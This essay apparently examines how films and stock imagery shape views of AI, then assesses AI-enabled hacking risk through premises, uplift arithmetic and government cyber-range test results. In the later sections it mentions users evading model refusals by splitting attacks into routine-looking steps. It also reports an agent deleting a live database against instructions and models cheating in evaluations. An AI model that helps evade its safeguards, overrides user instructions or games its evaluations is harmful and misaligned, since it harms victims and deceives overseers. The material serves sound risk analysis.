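Pictures had no significant effect by themselves. Their effect depended on the text beside them, but this interaction explained only about 1% of the variation in support. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence beside the Echo and the Siri logo, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the alarming sentence beside the Terminator and Ultron. This gap of about half a point probably overstates the effect of pictures, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 small groups, and those two groups also read different sentences. Even the least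 supportive group was on the favourable side of neutral.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to conclude from a picture alone, and that a matching text made the conclusion clear. They also note that a single sentence is a much weaker treatment than years of films and news stories. They measured opinions immediately after the treatment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

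Both experiments measured what people supported, but not what they pictured or which harms they thought likely. The Terminator picture could strengthen someone's idea of dangerous AI as a robot with a metal skull without changing their answer about public funding. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor rule out the effect that Vicsek and Pinter's interviews suggest. Bode and colleagues (2024) say in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence what different publics think.

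The experiments are also old for this subject. In March 2020, most Americans had never used anything like ChatGPT, and nobody had read news of AI agents breaking into companies. Films may influence people less now that they have other information about AI, just as films had less influence on the second wave of Hungarian students. Or the news of 2026 may have made the films seem more realistic. Repeating either experiment would help show which is true.

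### Stock pictures in the news

There is nothing to photograph in most news stories about AI, so picture editors usually illustrate them with humanoid robots, glowing brains and blue streams of computer code. Better Images of AI, a non-profit organisation, criticises these clichés and offers replacements. *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (Nadibaidze, 2024), written for the organisation, describes the military versions, which show metallic robots holding guns, pressing nuclear buttons or marching in ranks with angry faces.

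She objects that such pictures suggest military AI belongs to the future, when armed forces already use it. They also suggest that conscious machines will replace soldiers, when most plans involve people working with machines. A picture of robots rising against their makers makes the outcome look inevitable and leaves out the people who chose to build and use the weapons. She adds that readers seldom see AI used for logistics or data analysis, because guns are more photogenic.

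Pictures of killer robots appear partly because online outlets depend on free images and researchers often have no say in their book covers. Some outlets have printed such a picture with a caption explaining that killer robots do not look like this. Others have switched to photographs of drones and of soldiers at screens.

Campaigners sometimes use robot imagery deliberately. Stop Killer Robots, which wants an international ban on autonomous weapons, has a robot mascot called David Wreckham. But Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, attributes most of the science-fiction framing in that debate to the media and independent bloggers.

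News about hacking is also illustrated with robots. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published on the technology site TechRadar on 23 June 2026, reported a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away. TechRadar describes the picture above the article as "A robot's hand typing on a laptop keyboard".

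A model attacks a network by sending commands as text, so it doesn't need a hand or a keyboard. The picture makes this software attack look like a physical intrusion. Going by the 2020 experiment, adding a picture of a robot to an alarming headline might make readers slightly less favourable to AI. It might also give them a wrong idea of the attack, but that is a guess. This article appeared in TechRadar's section for professionals, whose readers presumably know that the robot is decoration. The risk of misunderstanding is greater for people who see only the picture and the headline on their phones.

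Nadibaidze thinks better pictures would include the people behind AI systems and the people they affect. For a cyber attack, that could mean a photograph of hospital staff filling in forms by hand because their computers are down.

### Officials who quote *Terminator*

Officials also borrow language from films. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) collects examples from the American defence establishment. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US military, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of what happens when a machine can kill and nobody can tell what is in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people, even if they make bad ones.

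Reynolds worries that this way of talking hides the more ordinary military uses of AI, such as targeting, intelligence analysis and cyber operations. It may also encourage an arms race, since no side wants to be the one without Terminator-like weapons.

The quotations show how officials talk, but not that a film changed a decision. Work's question was about a rival who accepts worse decisions in exchange for speed, and he could have asked it without mentioning Terminators. Carpenter suggests that silly metaphors like these also ease tension in arguments about serious matters.

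Some officials see AI's association with fiction as an obstacle. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people who had not seen military AI at work did not believe in it, and that they needed to believe it was "real and not just science fiction". Shanahan, who wanted more military AI, was complaining of the same problem that Vicsek and Pinter warn about.

### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

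In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer, believing it belongs to a games company. He starts what he thinks is a game and nearly causes a nuclear war. The film shows both the danger of a computer that an outsider can break into and the danger of a machine with too much control over nuclear missiles.

Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames* with Walter Parkes, had known the Reagans since childhood, when the couple came to dinner at his parents' house. He says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he called Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening at Camp David, the presidential retreat, for the weekend the film opened.

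According to *Dark Territory*, a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot at length to a White House meeting of officials and members of Congress on 8 June 1983, a few days after the screening. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. Kaplan writes that the question set off a series of memos, studies and working groups that ended 15 months later in National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

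Official documents support the beginning and end of this account. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) puts Reagan at Camp David on 4 June, and Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with him, remembers the evening. Reagan signed the directive on 17 September 1984. It warned that government computers were highly susceptible to unauthorised access, that foreign intelligence services were already exploiting this weakness extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could too.

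The middle of the story is an anecdote, though a fairly reliable one. Weinberg confirms that Reagan brought the film up with members of Congress, but most later writers rely on Kaplan for the exchange with Vessey, and the account has changed slightly in retelling. *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), a *New York Times* account, puts only "Could something like this really happen?" in quotation marks. The next sentence, about whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers, reads as the writer's explanation. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) attributes both sentences to Reagan.

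The difference matters because the shorter question could have been about either of the film's dangers, a break-in or a computer malfunction that almost causes a nuclear disaster. Weinberg recalls that Nancy Reagan asked nearly the same thing when the film ended, and he took her to mean the malfunction, whereas Vessey's staff answered a question about break-ins.

Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 June, two days after the reported question, mentions a meeting about security at nuclear installations but no film. An omission from one day's entry is very weak evidence, though he did sometimes write about films that affected him. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October records that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, left him "greatly depressed".

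Other evidence suggests that the government would have had to deal with computer security anyway. The White House's directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with advances in microelectronics and the rapid growth of computing and telecommunications, though it would probably not have mentioned *WarGames* even if the film had prompted it. A 12-page draft in the CIA's archive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a catalogue date of 1 September 1983. If that date is right, officials had a draft within three months of the film's release. They may have worked quickly because the president had asked, or they may have started earlier.

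Members of Congress had also taken an interest in computer security. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), a report by the government's auditors at GAO, found that the directive broadly matched the recommendations in a House subcommittee's report on the subject.

Still, the directive had consequences. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group issued a further policy under it, the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). The directive also put the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, in charge of securing computers far outside the military. Congressman Jack Brooks objected to giving a spy agency that role in Americans' daily lives, and Congress passed a law that took the role away.

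The film's part in hacking legislation is easier to see. According to New America, members of Congress watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on whether the country needed an anti-hacking law. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, says they described the film as a realistic picture of the threat. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal laws against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main American law on the subject. The use of the clips shows that lawmakers relied on the film to make their case, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

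Weinberg says it is "just not true" that films influenced Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union. The Washington Times (2018) likewise says that *WarGames* reinforced his opposition to nuclear weapons and did not create it. These remarks don't address whether the film influenced his policy on computer security, though people sometimes use them to dismiss that claim too. Reagan had held views on nuclear war for decades. He is much less likely to have held any on computer security, so a film could more easily have influenced him there.

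Most likely, computer security was a concern for specialists until the president's question brought it to the attention of people who could act on it. Nobody knows how much sooner the directive arrived as a result.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In 2023 President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain, the Entity, is an AI that tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not been worried about AI before seeing the film, it gave him plenty more to worry about.

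This is weaker evidence than the *WarGames* story. It rests on a remark by Reed, an aide who was promoting the order, and there is no sign that Biden asked a question that set officials to work. Reed's joke also implies that Biden was already worried. Reed mentioned other things that had impressed the president, including fake AI images of him and tools that clone a person's voice. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July, the month the film opened, so the work was under way before the film could have influenced it much.

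The Entity has no body and does its damage by getting into the networks of governments and intelligence agencies. It is among the well-known film AIs that most resemble a cyber threat, although it also has a plan for world domination and a human henchman.

### Whether fiction distorts policy

Some American legal scholars argue that decades of films about murderous computers have encouraged audiences to think badly of AI, and that policymakers should take this into account before accepting proposals to pause AI development, ban it temporarily or require developers to get a licence. A pause may also be hard to lift because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and licensing could slow innovation and make a country less competitive.

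The costs deserve attention, but they would be the same if nobody had made a film about AI. Only the claim about audiences depends on fiction, and the experiments give it little support. Young and Carpenter found no overall effect, and Bingaman and colleagues found a small one that appeared only with an alarming text. Fiction could also distort policy in the other direction, if people dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

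A belief that comes from a film can still be right. For example, someone who started to worry about house fires after seeing *The Towering Inferno* still has good reason to buy a smoke alarm.

Legal writing about robots tends to imagine them as science fiction does, as individual bodies separate from people. Rules written for such robots may not fit an AI agent, which can exist as many copies running on rented computers in several countries.

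*WarGames* is the main example of fiction helping. The film showed a real security weakness, which the screenwriters had learned about from the computer scientist Willis Ware. Lasker, one of the screenwriters, lived near the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, and met Ware there. The military said that outsiders could not reach its systems, but Ware told Lasker that this was nonsense, since officers left connections open so that they could work from home at weekends. Bankston says that Ware had warned the Defense Department about intrusions for years and been ignored. The film then brought his warning to the president, who raised it with the department.

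David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect". He found that many scientists advise on films hoping to frighten the public into supporting their cause. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on course to hit the Earth, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously. Kirby thinks they succeeded, though the scientists have an interest in believing that their films worked. If he is right, films can lead people to take a danger seriously as well as to ridicule it.

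*WarGames* also had a drawback. Bankston credits it with the popular image of the hacker as a lonely young man, which leaves out the foreign intelligence services that the directive was concerned with.

Science fiction influenced another of Reagan's policies, with worse results. In March 1983, less than three months before he saw *WarGames*, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. New America traces much of the plan to an advisory council led by the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, and says that Reagan took language for his speech from the council's reports while barely consulting his own experts. The government spent billions of dollars on the plan but had very little success intercepting missiles.

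The comparison is imperfect, since Niven and Pournelle were giving policy advice and the council also included aerospace professionals. But it suggests that checking whether a danger is real is more practical than asking whether the idea came from fiction. Reagan put his question about *WarGames* to people who could check, and they answered in a week.

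## The argument that cyber attacks are a likelier early harm

Reagan's question about *WarGames*, whether something like that could really happen, is also the one to ask about hacking with AI. People who expect AI to do harm through hacking sooner than through robots or engineered diseases rely on six premises:

1. Hackers work in software, so a language model can do the work itself.
2. An attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so a model can keep trying.
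3. Plenty of people already want to break into computers.
4. Extra copies of a model cost little.
5. Nobody needs a laboratory, a factory or a robot.
6. The AI needs no ill will, because its user supplies the motive.

If these premises hold, and if models are good at hacking, AI should make cyber attacks worse fairly soon. Only tests and real attacks can show how good the models are. Anyone can check the premises by thinking through what an attacker does, and most need a qualification.

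### How well the premises hold

An intruder finds a weakness, writes or borrows code to exploit it, and moves through the network by typing commands. A model with access to a command line can do all of this without buying any equipment. But a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and sells back the key, also has to rent servers, negotiate, launder the payment and avoid arrest, and better code doesn't help much with the laundering. Spies have fewer of these problems because they want the files rather than money.

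Hackers get fast feedback. They learn at once whether a password works, and a faulty script usually produces an error message that a model can read and act on within seconds. This feedback is most useful when attackers practise on their own copy of the software, where they can fail many times without being noticed. On the victim's network, failed attempts can lock accounts and set off alarms. Some things are also hard to check. An intruder may not know, for example, that the security team has noticed him and is watching what he does next.

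Many hackers already have both the skill and the motive to attack. Criminals have hacked for money, and governments for secrets, for decades. Biological attackers are much rarer. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, there has been only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests this is partly because disturbed loners who want to kill people usually lack a virologist's skill, and virologists rarely want to kill people. He fears that AI will give the loners that skill.

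This makes cyber harm more likely, but it also reduces the uplift from AI, because professional gangs already have good tools and know how to use them. Novices have the most to gain from AI, but most of them don't want to steal.

A gang can add a hundred AI agents mainly by paying for computing time, whereas it would have to find, trust and pay a hundred more hackers. Computing time can still be expensive. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) judged some of the attacks they studied too expensive to use widely, though they expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper. An attacker who rents a model also depends on the company that runs it, which can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody can do that to a model the attacker has downloaded. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may achieve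 less than a hundred different people.

An AI doesn't need ill will to assist in a cyber attack, but it does have to comply with the attacker's requests, and developers train their models to refuse plainly criminal ones. Users can get around this by, for example, splitting an attack into steps that each look like routine maintenance. Agents can also do damage when nobody involved wants any. The World Internet Conference cites a case from July 2025 in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes.

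### Skill, speed and volume

AI could give an attacker three kinds of uplift. Uplift in skill lets a novice do what used to need an expert, uplift in speed makes the same attack take less time, and uplift in volume lets attackers launch more attacks. These can occur together, but each causes a different problem for defenders. The figures in the examples that follow are invented.

Small gains in skill can add up because an attack usually has several steps that must all succeed. An attacker with an 80% chance of success at each of five steps has a 33% chance of completing them all (0.8⁵). If a model raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%.

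Speed matters most when attackers and defenders are racing each other. When a software maker publishes a fix for a security hole, the fix also helps attackers work out where the hole was. If a hospital takes seven days to install the fix and attackers need ten days to exploit the hole, the hospital is safe. If AI reduces the ten days to three, the hospital is exposed for four days, even though the attackers would have worked out the same exploit a week later without AI.

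Volume can make up for a loss of quality. A gang that makes 10 attempts a month, each with a 5% chance of success, can expect 0.5 successes a month. If it hands the work to AI agents that succeed only 3% of the time but make 100 attempts a month, it can expect 3 successes, six times as many.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success for each | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
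|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| AI agents | 100 | 3% | 3 | 95% |
| AI agents, and defenders halve the success rate | 100 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 78% |
| AI agents, and defenders cut the success rate to a sixth | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |

If defenders halve the success rate, the gang still expects three times as many successes as it had without AI. Defenders have to cut the rate by five-sixths to bring the expected number back to what it was without AI. The last column assumes that the attempts are independent. If all the agents try the same trick, they won't be, and a defender who fixes one flaw may stop all of them.

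More successes do not necessarily mean more harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate expected harm by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose the gang used to attack large firms, which lost £200,000 each time, and the AI agents attack small shops, which lose £20,000. The expected monthly loss falls from £100,000 to £60,000, even though the number of successful attacks rises sixfold. The gang could also do both. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to move towards smaller targets. Attackers now concentrate on software with millions of users, because a bug that takes an expert a long time to find has to bring in enough money to justify the work. A model could find thousands of easy bugs in products with only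 thousands of users, and could tailor an attack to each victim. People who are safe today because they are not worth a skilled criminal's time would lose that protection.

Murray and colleagues applied their formula to nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or running harmful software) to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated the effect of AI from its scores on two sets of hacking tasks. With the AI of October 2025, expected harm rose for seven of the nine. It rose most for amateur phishing, because models can already research a target and write a personalized email. It fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because skilled attackers might find unreliable AI tools more trouble than they were worth, and partly because of a quirk in how the estimators stated their uncertainty.

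No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because frequent attacks attract police attention and need more infrastructure. The tenfold rise in the worked example may therefore be too high, unless some of it comes from new attackers.

These numbers are very rough. Most came from language models told to act as cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts estimated one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller firms, and expected a much larger increase than the language models did. The gap was more than tenfold in places. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact figures.

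### The comparison with biology

Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon has to handle cells and laboratory equipment, and written instructions are of limited help with that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps with this kind of laboratory work.

In a study from June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The main test was whether participants could grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a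 virus that does not cause disease. They had a goal for each task but no protocol, and nobody to ask for help.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the number of successes equal. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

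Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not prove that AI is no help to novices in the laboratory.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 69% managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood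 of success" in several relevant areas. Anthropic may have measured something different, but the trial's results are consistent with a doubling and make a tripling look unlikely.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches more than reading about it. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice had little chance of spotting the error. Someone who had assembled the wrong DNA could wait up to 24 hours for the test result that showed it, whereas a novice hacker with a faulty script often gets an error message at once.

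The physical bottleneck may not last. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can already do some biological design work on their own, and suggests that automated laboratories may eventually let models run experiments and learn from the results. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their trial, which tested mid-2025 models with briefly trained users, to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do.

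No comparable public trial of hacking seems to exist. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a newcomer to hacking contests and surveys contestants, but this design cannot show how the newcomer would have done without AI. Murray and colleagues want controlled trials, but say that these are costly and that nobody could run a realistic one on elite state hackers. Nobody has measured uplift in hacking and in biology side by side, so the claim that hackers gain more rests on differences between the two kinds of work and on attacks that have already happened.

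### Objections

Other harms from AI came before hacking. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials. Before Ireland's presidential election that year, a deepfake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Some of the deaths that lawsuits link to chatbots also happened before the best-known AI-assisted intrusions. The World Internet Conference treats fraud, false content and cyber attacks as harms that are already common. It cites a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It sorts media reports automatically, so the rise partly reflects how much journalists write about AI.

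This objection defeats the claim that cyber attacks came first, but it does not affect the comparison with robot armies or engineered diseases. It also shows that hacking and manipulation overlap, since the criminals who imitated officials often wanted access to accounts, and phishing deceives a person to get into a computer. The familiar image of the manipulative AI is a better guide here than the robot, although a phishing model can write to thousands of people, far more than the one man Ava manipulates in *Ex Machina*.

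Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A software maker can have a model search its code for security flaws and fix them before release. The maker usually has better access to the code than an intruder does, and it can work openly. Amodei thinks defence has some hope of keeping up with attacks in cybersecurity if people invest in it. He is less hopeful about biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment take time to organise.

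Giving defenders early access to a model can also help. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, can find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies access before releasing it more widely. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says this gave defenders time to strengthen their systems, but calls it "an ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's choice. Finding a weakness also does not protect everyone, since every hospital and shop still has to install the fix.

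Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. If that expectation is wrong, their estimates are probably too high. Carlini and colleagues recommend defence in depth, which means using several barriers against intruders. In the worked example, three extra barriers that each stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would cut the success rate to an eighth. That would more than cancel the sixfold rise, provided that the trick that gets past one barrier does not also get past the others.

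Sceptics also point out that most intrusions use ordinary weaknesses, such as a reused password, an employee who clicks on a link or a fix that nobody installed. Because a patient teenager can already exploit these, frontier AI may seem to add nothing. That is a fair reply to anyone who imagines AI hacking as a series of brilliant discoveries. But attackers who rely on ordinary weaknesses have to try many targets, and an AI agent can do that tedious work all night. The objection is more useful as advice about remedies, because installing updates promptly and requiring a second check at login can stop AI agents as well as human attackers.

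Some people who give these warnings may profit from them. Amodei's company sells the kind of model he warns about, and a claim that a model is dangerously capable can also serve as advertising. Second Thoughts describes a related problem in biosecurity, where most of the public writing comes from advocacy and policy organisations with an incentive to focus on worst cases. These interests are a good reason to want independent evidence for Amodei's forecasts, but they don't affect the point that a hacker can tell when a password has worked.

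The most important objection for policy is that an early harm need not be the gravest. Amodei agrees. He wrote in January 2026 that AI-led cyber attacks had already happened, including large-scale ones and state espionage, but that biology worried him most because cyber attacks are much less likely to kill people. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks that had already arrived, and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own might come not long after. He was predicting the order in which these dangers would arrive, not ranking them by importance.

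Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI-assisted hacking is certain to cause ten deaths a year by disrupting hospitals, and that an engineered disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The hacking would almost certainly cause deaths first, but the disease's expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, a hundred times that of the hacking.

The World Internet Conference separates urgency from potential consequences for a similar reason. It recommends quick reporting and containment for harms that are frequent but local, and testing before release for those that could spread widely and be hard to reverse. Hacking can cause either kind of harm. A stolen customer list is a local problem, but an attack that shuts down a region's power could do irreversible damage.

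## What tests and real attacks show about AI and hacking

Frontier models can now take over a simulated company network without human help, and criminals and spies have used AI to attack real victims. The tests produce exact figures, but under artificial conditions. Most of what the public knows about the real attacks comes from the AI companies that discovered them.

### What a cyber range measures

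The simplest tests of hacking are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, and a real intruder may have to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

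A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence. Experts at AISI build theirs from machines, services and weaknesses arranged in a chain, so that an attacker has to complete one step to reach the next. This tests whether a model can plan and keep going over many hours. The chain begins just after the attacker has got into the network, so the range doesn't test whether the model could have broken in. It also doesn't test whether a security team would have removed it.

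If a single failure ended the attempt, a model that completed each step of a 32-step attack 95% of the time would finish the whole attack in only 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish in 72%. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap when a model solves a range that its predecessor never finished.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

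With only ten attempts, a model that finishes 3 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10, but luck alone could explain that improvement. Better evidence of progress comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, while the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

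Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network because they had no defenders and the tests didn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI tracks the speed of progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates the longest tasks that each model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. It is hard to say how much better, because they succeeded at nearly all the tasks and only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

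### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and nobody deliberately planted a way through it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

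On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two AI models had solved its hardened cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the typical time and cost of a run, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
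|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run cost about $11 an hour, less than the British minimum wage.

The researchers gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrator access to the research part of the network. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

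Because all 12 attempts targeted the same network, the 12 successes are strong evidence about this network but much weaker evidence about others.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a smaller improvement in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels don't match what models find difficult. GPT-6 Astra is clearly much better at hacking than its predecessor, but the jump from 0% to 100% on Zero Energy exaggerates the difference.

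### How far the Zero Energy result extends

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms. The network's security updates dated from before September 2026, and the researchers turned off one Windows protection because it did not work properly in the simulation.

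AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. The next version will correct this and test models from both outside and inside the network.

The router error weakens the claim that the models defeated the defences as designed. But real companies make this sort of error too, and AISI's review had missed it. A model that exploits a mistake its testers did not know about is doing what an intruder does, though it may be hard to distinguish from a model that cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

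Other conditions probably made the test harder. The simulated company had no staff who might click on a malicious link and no neglected old machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the network may be more secure than many real ones. He also said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible and perhaps likely that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves.

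AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is a reasonable description of what the models can do on this network without safeguards. A criminal's chance of success against a real company could still be lower, because the criminal has to get into the company's network, avoid its security team and obtain a model that will help.

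The last of these is difficult with GPT-6 Astra but not impossible. OpenAI tested attempts to get round the model's safeguards and found that it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with eight independent tries would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. In practice the tries would not be independent, and because OpenAI monitors accounts, the person might not get eight.

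Users download open-weight models and run them themselves, so nobody can monitor how they are used. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Extrapolating from this, Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, but AISI cautions that its measurements do not show whether open-weight models will reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

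### Why these tests do not measure uplift

AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker. That would require comparing people with AI to people without it, and Zero Energy included neither group.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three attackers try to take over this network:

- An expert team would succeed 80% of the time without AI. With an unrestricted model, it succeeds every time, so the uplift is 20 percentage points, plus whatever time it saves.
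- A novice would never succeed without AI. With the same model he gives it the objective, goes to bed and succeeds every time, an uplift of 100 points.
- Another novice has only the public version, which refuses to help. His uplift is zero.

AISI's result would be 12 out of 12 in all three cases.

The result is still relevant to uplift, because a user's skill adds little when the model needs only an objective. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that a coding agent can now write and run the scripts that attackers once had to write themselves. RAND adds that some people may still find installing such an agent daunting, though this barrier is falling. These are good reasons to expect uplift for novices, but they don't show how large it would be.

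Measuring how much AI helps people hack would take a randomised trial like the one in biology, with participants attacking a simulated network instead of growing cells. RAND also recommends tests with active defenders.

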